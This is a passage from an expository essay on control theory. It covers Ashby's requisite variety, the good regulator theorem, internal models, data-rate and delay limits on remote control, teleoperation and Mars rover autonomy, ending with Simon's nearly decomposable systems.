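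A less demanding remedy is an intermediate molecule that the messenger switches on and then leaves, so the messenger spends less time attached. Barton and Sontag (2013), in *The Energy Costs of Insulators in Biochemical Networks*, concluded that suppressing the remaining back-action takes a lot of fuel. Deshpande and Ouldridge disagree. They found that making the messenger bind the intermediate more weakly reduces both back-action and fuel use. However, stray reactions disrupt weak binding more easily, and they suspect that it follows fast signals poorly. Their result holds for signals slow enough for the system to settle, so it doesn't establish how much fuel good insulation needs when the signal changes quickly.

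In *What Is the Trait d'Union between Retroactivity and Molecular Communication Performance Limits?*, Ratti, Magarini and Del Vecchio (2022) distinguish this back-action from feedback. A designer can remove feedback and still send the signal, but cannot send it without some back-action.

Both kinds of influence are present in a remotely operated crane. The hoist motor is still on the crane, and the load pulls on it just as hard. Only the part that issues commands has moved to the office. The load does not pull on the operator's lever unless the designers have added force feedback. The operator gets feedback through the cameras. If someone switched them off, the lever would still work, but the operator would be issuing commands without feedback, as the heater's timer does.

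## The model a controller needs of what it controls

An experienced crane operator whose cameras fail while she is lowering a container can still bring it to rest. She knows roughly how fast it was coming down, how long the hoist takes to stop and how far the load swings afterwards. She can use this knowledge in place of the picture, at least for a short time, which a newcomer could not do.

Several theorists have argued that every successful controller, even a simple device, contains a model of its plant, the system it controls. If so, a controller is never wholly distinct from its plant, because it reproduces part of the plant internally. But a controller with a model can also work for a while without the plant, so having one may make the two easier to separate.

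### Enough responses to go round

Ashby began with a counting argument based on an imagined game. One player, D (the disturbance), picks a row of a table. A second player, R (the regulator), sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| Disturbance 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
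| Disturbance 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

If R wants *a*, he can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. He could force *b* or *c* just as reliably.

No column of this table contains the same letter twice. In other words, for any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. That is the condition for Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. Suppose there are 12 disturbances and only three responses. R must choose one cell in each of the 12 rows. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can fill at most three of the chosen cells. The 12 cells therefore contain at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, however well R plays. To hold the outcome constant he would need 12 responses. If we measure each variety by its logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction:

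*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

The condition matters because many plants absorb part of the disturbance themselves. If an outcome can appear twice in a column, the minimum in the example falls from four outcomes to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this buffering and subtracts a further constant for it. Ashby's extreme example is the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing, while a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust differently. The walls of a house likewise turn a gusty night into a slow fall in temperature, which is one reason a thermostat with two responses can cope with so many kinds of weather. The thermostat also selects a response every few minutes, so over an hour it can produce many patterns of heating.

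The law sets the minimum number of responses a controller needs, but not which ones it should give. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room and shuts off in a cold one, has as many responses as a working one. R wins because his answers fit the table, which for Ashby stood for the external world. R's list of answers therefore holds some information about the world, because anyone who saw it and knew that the answers always produced *a* could work out where every *a* in the table was.

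### What Conant and Ashby proved

Fourteen years later, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant made a much bigger claim. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) argues that regulating a system requires modelling it. Someone who wants to regulate the traffic around an airport has to model that traffic, and a brain has to model its surroundings to keep the organism alive.

Their theorem concerns a system whose state *s* varies with fixed probabilities. A regulator gives a response *r*, which may be partly random, and *s* and *r* together determine the outcome. They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of their spread that is zero if the outcome is always the same. The best regulators make this entropy as small as possible.

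Suppose a best regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not the best. All of a best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and we can remove all but one of them without raising the entropy. The resulting regulator gives exactly one response to each state. Its responses are a function of the system's states, *r* = *h*(*s*), which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

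Suppose a heater has two identical burners, and the room needs one on a cold day and both on a freezing day. A regulator that always lights the left burner on cold days is a model in this sense. One that picks a burner at random on cold days keeps the room just as steady, but its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby called such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators, although their title refers to every good regulator.

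The proof also defines "model" very loosely. A heater with its switch fixed in one position counts as a model of any room that would stay at the same temperature anyway. "Good" is defined just as loosely, since a room that is always at 45 degrees has the same entropy as one that is always at 20. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions complaints about both words, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says that the theorem relies on premises that real settings are unlikely to meet.

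The title has nevertheless remained more influential than the proof. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model and infers that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby's definition doesn't clearly support this inference, because the thermostat's switch can be on or off at the same temperature.

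Conant and Ashby were thinking mainly of regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before any error appears. Their example is a cow in an icy wind. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But the skin feels the cold first, so a thermometer in the brain shows the temperature rising without any initial fall. Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error inferior because it cannot begin until some error has occurred. However, it requires less knowledge. A thermostat heats the room until it is warm, while a regulator that responds to the wind must somehow embody how much heat each wind calls for.

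### A copy of the disturbance

The cruise control described earlier responds to error but never quite removes it, because without a shortfall in speed it would close the throttle completely. An engineer can fix this by adding a running total of past errors, like the one in the motorised door. Suppose the controller adds a twentieth of the current shortfall to the throttle angle every second. On the flat, the car does 65 miles per hour with the throttle at 6.5 degrees. When it meets a 1% slope, it slows to 60. The throttle then opens to 6.75 degrees, 6.875 and so on towards 7, while the speed climbs to 62.5, 63.75 and eventually 65. The shortfall is then zero, so the total stays at 7.

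This works because a steady slope is constant, and a running total stays constant when nothing is added to it. On a hill that steepens by a tenth of a per cent every second, the same controller leaves the car one mile per hour too slow. A second running total that feeds the first can remove this error. For a road that rises and falls in regular waves, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period as the waves.

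Engineers call this the *internal model principle*. Francis and Wonham proved its best-known version for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version that applies to almost any kind of system. It assumes that the outside world produces the disturbances, or the reference values to follow, by a fixed rule that the controller cannot affect. Wherever the whole system starts, it must eventually settle into a pattern that the outside world determines, and from then on the error must be exactly zero. The controller must respond only to the error, so that it runs by itself whenever the error is zero. Different states of the outside world must also leave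 the controller in different states. Under these assumptions, the controller's own changes faithfully copy the changes in the outside world. On the wavy road, for example, a controller with zero error gets no information about the hills, yet the throttle keeps moving in time with them, so the controller must be generating that pattern itself.

The theorem assumes that the controller works by error feedback. Wonham argues that error feedback is also necessary if regulation has to remain perfect when the details of the plant and its surroundings change. Sontag points out that the theorem needs some such condition, because a system whose output is zero whatever its input regulates perfectly but contains no model.

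The controller here copies the source of the disturbance, not the plant. Its running total reflects the tendency of slopes to stay the same, but nothing about the engine. If the engine wears until a degree of throttle produces 9 miles per hour instead of 10, the error still vanishes, only slightly more slowly. So the controller has to suit the road much more closely than it has to suit the car. The design still has to take some account of the car, because if the engine gave 40 miles per hour per degree, each correction would be twice as large as it should be and the speed would swing back and forth for ever.

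Error feedback can thus achieve perfect control, which Conant and Ashby said it could not, but only after a delay and only against disturbances that follow a known pattern. The car runs slow while the total builds up, and another change of slope makes it slow again.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) doubt that many real controllers meet the principle's assumptions. A controller that has to stay within a margin of its target despite noise must keep reacting to the plant even while it is succeeding, as an ordinary thermostat does within its one-degree band. They found it equally hard to justify the standard proofs' assumption that, once the system has settled, the state of the outside world determines the state of everything else. Without this assumption, they could prove only that the controller's changes are a simplified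 version of those in the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. They also stress that a theorist finds this "model" by comparing two descriptions, and that someone who opened the controller might not find any component that corresponds to it.

### Whether the governor represents the engine's speed

Watt's governor falls outside the internal model principle because it never quite removes the error. In 1995, van Gelder used the governor to argue more broadly that a device can regulate very well without representing anything.

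He compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computerised one, which would measure the engine's speed and check it against the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate a new valve setting, move the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, because its parts all move continuously and at the same time.

Van Gelder gave four reasons for not saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed, though he agreed that it is tempting to say so. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. The two are not really correlated, because the arms lag behind the speed except when both are steady. His main reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too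 subtle for the word "represent" to capture.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered that a representation involves three things: something to represent, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on that information. In Watt's governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the valve. The wheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that a lever could use. Anyone who explains this has explained a representation, even without using the word. Because of the lag, the arms are sometimes a little wrong, but representations can be wrong. Bechtel also saw no reason why one thing could not stand in for another that it affects.

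Bechtel has the stronger argument, but he defends only the modest claim that the governor's arms represent the engine's present speed. No part of the governor corresponds to the weight of the flywheel or the pressure in the boiler, so it can't predict what the engine will do next. Bechtel calls such representations low-level and leaves open whether other tasks, such as long-range planning, require a higher kind. He also remarks that a system with representations can operate on them without needing the world, but the governor can't do that. If the belt to its spindle snaps, the balls sink, the valve opens wide and the engine races.

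### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Van Gelder and Bechtel argued about what is in the governor. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues asked instead what an observer can consistently attribute to a regulator. This let them prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator, whereas Conant and Ashby's applies only to the simplest ones.

One formal account treats an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that move in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state then determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading, and the reading and the agent's old state determine the agent's next state. An observer chooses a *good set* of satisfactory combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*,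 a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside.

Take a thermostat with two states, on and off, in a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the heater on at 19 or below and off at 20 or above. The observer counts 19 and 20 as good, whether the heater is on or off.

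If the system starts at (on, 19), the room warms to 20 and the thermostat switches off, giving (off, 20). The room then cools to 19 and the thermostat switches on again. These two combinations form a regulating set. The other two good combinations are not in the set, because (on, 20) leads to 21 degrees and (off, 19) leads to 18.

To find the agent's "beliefs", the observer looks up which environment states go with each agent state in the regulating set. Here "on" goes with 19 and "off" with 20, so the observer can describe the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 when it is on and at 20 when it is off. These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who knows the room is at 19, heats it for one step and then reads 20 should conclude that it is at 20, and by then the thermostat has switched to "off", the state that goes with 20. Virgo and colleagues proved that an agent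 is a good regulator exactly when at least one of its states has a belief attached and the beliefs found in this way never exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open and never include a state that the observer counts as bad. The proof is short because "the system never leaves the set" and "the beliefs never rule out what happens next" are the same condition.

Some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that the door is somewhere in the regulating set, never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes with every clue.

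The thermostat's beliefs can become trivial too. Suppose we move it to a cellar that swings between 19 and 20 degrees by itself, whatever the heater does. All four combinations now form a regulating set, and an observer who chooses it will attribute the belief "19 or 20" to the thermostat in both states. But (on, 19) and (off, 20) still form a smaller regulating set, and an observer who prefers that one gets the original, definite beliefs back. The theorem allows both. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs partly to the observer, although the patterns that make it possible are real. (Whether being an agent at all depends on such a choice is a question about boundaries.)

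The definition of a good regulator also includes controllers that can't correct for disturbances left out of the environment. In the original room, a timer with no sensor that switches on and off at alternate steps will keep the temperature between 19 and 20 indefinitely if it is started at the right moment. It has the same regulating set as the thermostat and therefore the same beliefs. If a draught then cools the room by one degree, the thermostat returns to its old cycle within a few steps, but the timer leaves the temperature swinging between 18 and 19. An observer who cares about draughts has to include them in the environment. If the draughts recur and 18 degrees is also acceptable, the thermostat is still a good regulator, but the timer is not, because the room gets another degree colder with each draught.

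### Steering without the signal

The timer behaves like a thermostat that has lost its sensor and repeats the pattern that used to work. Wonham quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who thought that an internal model lets us predict events and so saves time, expense and even life. He also quotes Mark Twain, who trained as a pilot on the Mississippi. Twain's teacher told him to learn the river so well that "you can always steer by the shape that's in your head".

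To run without feedback for a time, a controller needs a model of the plant as well as of the disturbance. A pilot, for example, has to know how his boat responds to the wheel. With feedback, the designer doesn't need to know much about the plant, but a predictive model can take the place of feedback only if whoever built or trained the model knew the plant well.

How long it can do so depends on how small mistakes affect the plant. A pilot who steers one degree off course in the dark drifts about 17 metres sideways for every kilometre. If he starts in the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, he reaches the edge after 5.7 kilometres, or after twice that distance if he is only half a degree off.

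The chemist's tank is less forgiving. Suppose its controller loses the thermometer and relies on an estimate *z* of the temperature error *x*. It supplies *u* = −3*z* and updates the estimate with its model of the tank. The tank and the model then follow

d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u* and d*z*/d*t* = *z* + *u*.

Subtracting one from the other gives

d(*x* − *z*)/d*t* = *x* − *z*.

The cooling has dropped out, so no choice of cooling can slow the growth of the mistake. If the estimate is wrong by a hundredth of a degree when the thermometer fails, it is wrong by a whole degree after 4.6 units of time. A thermometer ten times as accurate would delay this by only 2.3 units. A small fault in the model has a similar effect. If the reaction is 5% stronger than in the model, a tank that starts one degree too hot cools at first but is a degree too hot again after 3.9 units, even though the first estimate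 was perfect.

In an ordinary room, temperature errors fade because extra heat leaks out through the walls. If the thermostat's sensor fails on a still winter evening and the heater keeps supplying the same heat, the room stays near 20 degrees until the weather changes or someone opens a window, and then it settles at a new temperature. The householder can leave the repair until morning, but the chemist needs a new reading within a few units of time, however good the model is.

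## How delay and limited information restrict remote control

Suppose the chemist goes home and controls the tank over a telephone line. The distance does not appear in the tank's equation. It affects the tank only through the line's data rate and the delay between taking a reading and the resulting cooling reaching the liquid. A slow line across the street can therefore work worse than a fast one across a continent.

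### How many bits a controller needs

A message of *R* bits can distinguish 2^*R* cases, so three bits can distinguish eight. An unstable plant keeps multiplying the controller's uncertainty about it, so the controller can stabilize the plant only if messages reduce that uncertainty faster than the plant multiplies it.

Let *x* be the error in a plant that moves in steps, and let

*x*(next) = *λx* + *u* + *w*.

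Here *λ* is the factor by which the error grows in one step, *u* is the controller's command, and *w* is an unknown disturbance that can lie anywhere in a range of width Ω. Suppose the controller knows only that *x* is somewhere in an interval of width *L*. A message of *R* bits can divide this interval into 2^*R* pieces and identify the right one, which leaves a width of at least *L*/2^*R* in the worst case. The plant then stretches this by *λ*, and the disturbance adds Ω. The command shifts the interval but doesn't narrow it, just as the cooling dropped out of the equation for the chemist's mistaken estimate. With equal pieces, the new width is

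*L*(next) = *λL*/2^*R* + Ω.

The width stays bounded only if 2^*R* is greater than *λ*, or in other words if

*R* > log₂ *λ*.

If *λ* is 8, three bits per step exactly cancel the growth, but the disturbances still add Ω at every step, so the uncertainty grows forever. With four bits, it settles at 2Ω. Whether the uncertainty stays bounded depends only on the long-run average rate, so a link that alternates between three and four bits is also sufficient.

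This is the simplest case of the *data-rate theorem*. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, gives an example in which one bit per step is enough for control. The error *x* grows by a factor *λ* of 3/2 at each step, and a disturbance adds between −0.5 and 0.5. The sensor reports only whether *x* is positive. The controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 if it isn't. If *x* is between 0 and 2, growth and disturbance take it to somewhere between −0.5 and 3.5, and the command brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds on the negative side. An error that starts between −2 and 2 therefore stays in that range, although the controller never receives its value.

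Most plants have several quantities that affect one another. Engineers describe such a plant by its *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it multiplies errors in particular combinations of those quantities. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, give the general condition, which Nair and Evans had proved:

*R* > the sum of log₂|*η*| over every eigenvalue *η* whose size is at least 1.

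A plant with eigenvalues 8, 2 and ½ needs more than 3 + 1 = 4 bits per step. The third combination needs no bits because its errors halve by themselves. The proof follows the same idea as before, but it tracks the volume of the region where the state might lie instead of the width of an interval, as Gupta and Murray explain in *Networked Control with Digital Noiseless Channels*.

For a plant that changes continuously, the sum becomes 1.44 bits per unit of time for each unit of growth rate. The chemist's tank therefore needs more than 1.44 bits per unit of time, and the tank with the stronger reaction, whose errors grow four times as fast, needs more than 5.8. An ordinary room needs no information to stop its errors from growing, but it needs some to stay at 20 degrees on a windy night.

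Researchers who made different assumptions about the sensor, the coding and the controller repeatedly found the same minimum rate at which the link must carry information. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, took this as a sign that the minimum depends only on the plant. They defined the rate at which a plant generates information without referring to any controller. They then proved that a controller can hold the plant within a given region only if the link carries information at least that fast, so a better controller cannot make up for a link that carries less.

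The theorem assumes that the disturbance can take any value within its range. Sahai and Mitter mention a plant with *λ* = 4 whose disturbance is always +1 or −1. By the formula, the link would need to carry more than two bits per step, but one is enough, because a controller that knows the starting state and the plant's law can work out everything except the sign. With a good model, the link only has to carry what the model can't predict.

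### Why capacity is not enough on an unreliable link

Real links lose and corrupt messages. The usual measure of such a link is its *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry messages with as few errors as desired if the receiver can wait. Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948. Someone downloading a film can wait, but the error in an unstable plant grows in the meantime.

Sahai and Mitter constructed an extreme case, a link that carries a real number with unlimited decimal places at each step but loses half of the messages at random. Its capacity is infinite. They used it to control the plant with *λ* = 3/2. Each message that arrives gives the controller the exact error, which the controller then cancels. During a run of losses, the error grows by half at each step, and each further loss halves the probability of the run. With each additional loss, the run's contribution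 to the average size of the error is multiplied by 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, so the average stays bounded. But its contribution to the average *squared* error is multiplied by 9/4 × 1/2 = 9/8, so that average increases without limit.

Whether the link is good enough therefore depends on how fast damage grows with the size of the error. The link is good enough if doubling the error doubles the damage, but if it quadruples the damage, as doubling the speed of a collision quadruples its energy, the damage from rare, long gaps in communication outweighs all the rest.

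Sahai and Mitter replaced capacity with *anytime capacity*, which also requires the chance of a mistake about any past message to fall quickly over time. To keep the average squared error bounded, this chance must fall by a factor of at least *λ*² per step, which is 2.25 here. On their link it only halves each step, because even a message that repeats everything sent so far has an even chance of being lost. Halving is enough to keep the average error, without squaring, bounded, because that requires a factor of only 1.5.

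They also imagined a bystander who watches the same plant over a second link of the same kind, after the controller has stabilised it over a better one. The bystander's average squared error stays bounded, even though half the reports go missing. Watching remotely is easier than controlling remotely, even when the watcher and the controller want to know the same thing, because only the controller's wrong guesses affect the plant, changing the next state that the controller must deal with.

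*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar condition for wireless links whose data rate varies randomly. A good average rate doesn't guarantee stability on such a link, because the error can grow more while the rate is low than the controller can correct while it is high.

### How long a controller can wait

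A controller on a slow link responds to an error that has since changed. If its correction is too weak, the error keeps growing, and if the correction is too strong, the controller overshoots by more each time. The range of strengths that avoids both problems narrows as the delay increases and eventually disappears.

Let *a* be the rate at which the error grows by itself, *k* the strength of the correction, and *τ* the total delay around the loop. Then

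d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *kx*(*t* − *τ*).

While the error changes slowly, its value a time *τ* ago was roughly *x* − *τ* d*x*/d*t*. Putting this into the equation gives

(1 − *kτ*) d*x*/d*t* = −(*k* − *a*)*x*.

The error shrinks if *k* is greater than *a* and *kτ* is less than 1. Both can be true only if *aτ* is less than 1. Mirkin (2024) does the calculation without the approximation in *Time Delays in Control Systems*. This changes the upper limit on *k*, but *aτ* < 1 remains the condition for any simple proportional correction to work. An uncorrected error grows to 2.7 times its size in a time of 1/*a*, so the correction has to arrive within that time.

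Mirkin's formula gives the following limits for the chemist's tank, where *a* is 1. The last column shows the error that remains if an outside source steadily adds one unit of heating.

| Strength of correction, *k* | Longest delay before the tank becomes unstable | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 10 |

The chemist can tolerate a longer delay by correcting more gently, but the tank then drifts much further from the right temperature. Also correcting for the running total of past errors, as the cruise control does, would remove the remaining error. But if the cooling includes three times this total as well as three times the present error, the longest tolerable delay falls from 0.44 to 0.31. Responding to how fast the error is changing allows a longer delay, and in theory raises the limit on *aτ* from 1 to 2.

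### What prediction costs

The controller can compensate for the delay if it has a model of the tank. It multiplies the old reading by e^(*aτ*) to account for growth since then, and adds the effect of the cooling it has applied in the meantime. If the model and the reading are perfect, this gives the present error, and the controller can act as if there were no delay. The engineer Otto Smith proposed the first controller of this kind in 1957. Mirkin explains that Smith's version generally fails on plants that are unstable without control, but that later designs overcome this.

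Prediction multiplies any error in the reading by the same factor, e^(*aτ*), just as the chemist's small mistake grew after the thermometer failed. For the tank, a delay of three units makes this factor 20.

Delay limits even the best linear controller. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) proved that in the worst case any linear controller magnifies measurement noise at least e^(*aτ*) times, where *a* is the rate at which errors grow and *τ* is the delay. Their example is a person balancing a stick on one palm, who takes about 0.3 seconds to respond to what they see. For a light stick 1.5 metres long, the factor is at least 2.6. For a stick a quarter as long, errors grow twice as fast and the factor is at least 6.5, which is why a pencil is so much harder to balance than a broom. If the person watches a point a third of the way up the long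 stick instead of near the top, the factor rises to about 15, because the stick can swing while that point hardly moves.

The controller also needs an accurate value for the delay. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied how far the delay can depart from its expected value before the loop becomes unstable. As Mirkin states their result, no linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate an unexpected extra delay of 2/*a* or more. For the tank, this limit is two units of time.

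An aggressively tuned predictive controller may tolerate far less, even with a plant that doesn't run away. Mirkin analyses a plant whose output accumulates its input, like the level in a tank being filled. At one setting of Smith's controller, the delay can exceed its expected value by 140% before the loop becomes unstable. Increasing the strength of the correction by about 0.01% reduces that margin to 67%. The loop then also becomes unstable if the delay is less than half its expected value, so a faster link could cause instability.

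Delay also increases the demands on a noisy link. Braslavsky and colleagues (2003) studied a controller that sends an analogue signal with no coding. They found that the signal needs a minimum power relative to the noise, and that this minimum corresponds to the capacity the data-rate theorem requires. *Effects of Time Delay on Feedback Stabilisation over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2004) adds a delay, which multiplies the minimum by e^(2*aτ*) for a plant with one growing error. For the tank, a delay of one unit means the signal must be more than seven times as powerful. With digital coding, a fixed delay does not change the minimum number of bits, according to Gupta and Murray's statement of the theorem, but the controller still has to correct an error that has had longer to grow.

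### How people cope with delay

In the early 1960s, engineers expected to operate machinery on the Moon from Earth, with a delay of about 2.6 seconds between sending a command and seeing its result. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested how such a delay would affect an operator. He inserted a delay between a mechanical arm that the operator moved and a second arm that copied it.

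Most of the operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a movement, then stopped until they could see the result before making the next one. Each movement was open-loop, since the operator got no feedback until it was over. Ferrell could accurately predict how long a task would take with a delay from the way people did it without one, because the extra time depended mainly on how often they had to stop. If a task takes ten seconds without delay and needs four stops, and each stop adds a three-second delay plus 0.2 seconds to react, it should take about 23 seconds.

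People begin to work like this even at short delays. In a later simulation, operators gave up continuous control once the delay reached a quarter of a second. They took longer as the delay increased, but their final alignment was just as accurate.

Move-and-wait works because a block on a table stays where it is while the operator waits. It would be useless for the chemist's tank, worse for a stick on a palm, and is awkward for driving. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, had thirty people steer a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 miles per hour with a delay of 2.6 seconds. At the top speed, the vehicle travelled almost six metres before the driver saw the effect of a turn. The drivers had a display that used a model to predict where the vehicle would be, compensating for the delay as Smith's controller does.

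Force feedback makes delay harder to deal with. An operator can ignore a delayed picture until the arm has stopped, but a delayed force still pushes on the hand. Suppose the remote arm meets resistance and the operator feels the force one second late. If the hand completes a back-and-forth movement every two seconds, it has reversed direction by then, so the force pushes it along instead of holding it back. The hand moves further, the remote arm copies it, and a larger force comes back. With a direct mechanical linkage, the force would have taken energy out of the movement, but the delayed link adds energy from its own power supply.

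*Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, a paper on research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a delay of half a second to two seconds for controlling a robot in Earth orbit through relay satellites. It concludes that direct control with force feedback is infeasible over such a link. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviews later methods that can stop the link from feeding energy into the movement by transforming the signals. Even with these methods, the operator feels each contact late.

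Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed moving part of the controller to the remote site instead, using a computer there "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". They called this *supervisory control*, and set out designs for it in *Supervisory control of manipulation* (1967). The distant person sets a goal, such as "pick up that block", and a local automatic controller carries it out, using its own sensors to close the gripper before the block slips. This helps even on a fast link, because a gripper may have to respond sooner than any human operator could. Designers can choose how much control to hand over. Sheridan's review covers systems ranging from an arm that only adjusts its stiffness when it touches something to much more extensive local automation.

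Supervisory control also reduces the information the link has to carry. If the chemist leaves a working controller beside the tank, the tank with its controller no longer runs away, so the data-rate theorem requires no minimum flow of information from the chemist's home. The chemist can send a new reference value once a week. The fast loop still needs 1.44 bits per unit of time, but a short wire between the tank and the controller now carries them.

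### Driving on Mars

Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there. At the average distance, a round trip takes 25 minutes. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, has a top speed of about 4 centimetres per second. If a driver on Earth saw a boulder in a picture from the rover and immediately sent an order to stop, the rover, at top speed, would have travelled 60 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order. In practice the delay is longer, because the team normally sends a set of instructions about once per Martian day.

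Engineers on Earth could help even less during the landing. The descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and a signal took more than eleven to reach Earth. By the time the engineers learned that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, it was already on the ground. The spacecraft's own computer had to decide when to open the parachute and where to set the rover down.

For ordinary driving, people on Earth choose the destination, study pictures of the terrain and lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The Perseverance rover's software scans up to 15 metres ahead for rocks and other hazards, plans a path between them and steers the wheels. NASA said in December 2025 that Perseverance had driven nearly 40 kilometres, more than 90% of it using autonomous driving.

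Until recently the rover also depended on Earth to determine its exact position. Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover tracked its own movements, and on a long drive its estimate could be wrong by more than 35 metres. If the error meant it might be near dangerous ground, it stopped and waited for instructions, much as Ferrell's operators stopped to wait for a picture. In February 2026 NASA reported that Perseverance could now work out its position to within about 25 centimetres by comparing its own panoramas with maps made from orbit. This moved another decision from Earth to Mars, so the rover no longer has to lose a day waiting for instructions.

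NASA used generative AI to plan two Perseverance drives in December 2025. The AI did its work on Earth, so the division of labour between Earth and Mars stayed the same. It took over a slow planning task that the communication delay had never required a machine to do. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had developed the system with Anthropic's Claude models. The system used orbital images and slope data to identify boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced the waypoints that human planners normally choose. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

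A decision has to be made near the plant if an error would grow too large to correct during the wait for an answer. A rover therefore has to avoid rocks by itself, but scientists on Earth can choose which ancient river delta it explores, because the delta will not change while they decide. Most of the rover's other goals can also be set on Earth. In the short run, delay makes the rover's behaviour more separate from its operators, since nothing they do now can affect its next metre of travel. Over several days, the rover and its operators still depend on each other, because the operators use each day's pictures to plan the next day's route.

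Delay doesn't mean that people on Earth must set every goal, though. NASA's older rover Curiosity has software that can choose rocks for its laser to analyse after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new surroundings. Scientists could choose the rocks themselves later, but they would lose time waiting. They still tell the software what kind of rock to look for.

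## Dividing control into levels

A driver on Earth can choose a Mars rover's destination without planning each turn of its wheels. This works only because the driver, at the upper level of control, can ignore most of what happens below. In 1962 the American economist Herbert Simon described a kind of system that allows this, using the example of heat in an office building.

### Rooms and cubicles

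Take a small version of Simon's building, with two rooms, A and B, and outer walls that let no heat through. A thin partition divides each room into two cubicles, and a thick wall separates the rooms. For every degree of difference, a cubicle's temperature moves towards its room-mate's at 1 degree per minute, but towards that of the cubicle across the wall at only 0.01 degrees per minute. For one cubicle in room A,

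d*a*₁/d*t* = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) + 0.01(*b*₁ − *a*₁),

and the other three follow equations of the same form. Adding and subtracting these equations shows that the difference within a room shrinks at a rate of 2 per minute, while the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at 0.02. If the cubicles start at 26 and 22 degrees in room A and at 18 and 14 in room B, the differences are as follows.

| Time | Difference within each room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
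|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 0.07 | 7.7 |
| 1 hour | Almost 0 | 2.4 |
| 4 hours | Almost 0 | 0.07 |

Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. For the first few minutes, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. If room B had started ten degrees warmer, room A's average temperature after two minutes would be only 0.2 degrees higher. Over several hours, room B affects room A, but only through room B's average temperature. Room A's average is the same whether room B's cubicles start at 18 and 14 degrees or both start at 16.

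A caretaker who looks after the whole building therefore needs only one thermometer per room, provided he doesn't read it too soon. Half a minute after the start, the warmer cubicle in room A is still 0.7 degrees above the room's average, but after two minutes it is only 0.04 degrees above. If the partition between the rooms were thin as well, the temperature differences between cubicles and between rooms would shrink at the same rate, and there would never be a time when the caretaker could ignore the cubicles but still had to think about the rooms.

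Simon thought most complex systems were roughly like this. In a company, for example, people deal mostly with others in their own department. He knew of exceptions, such as household spending, which is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy. *The architecture of complexity*, a commentary on Simon, agrees that hierarchy is essential to complex systems, but says it is only a hope that connections across the hierarchy matter less.

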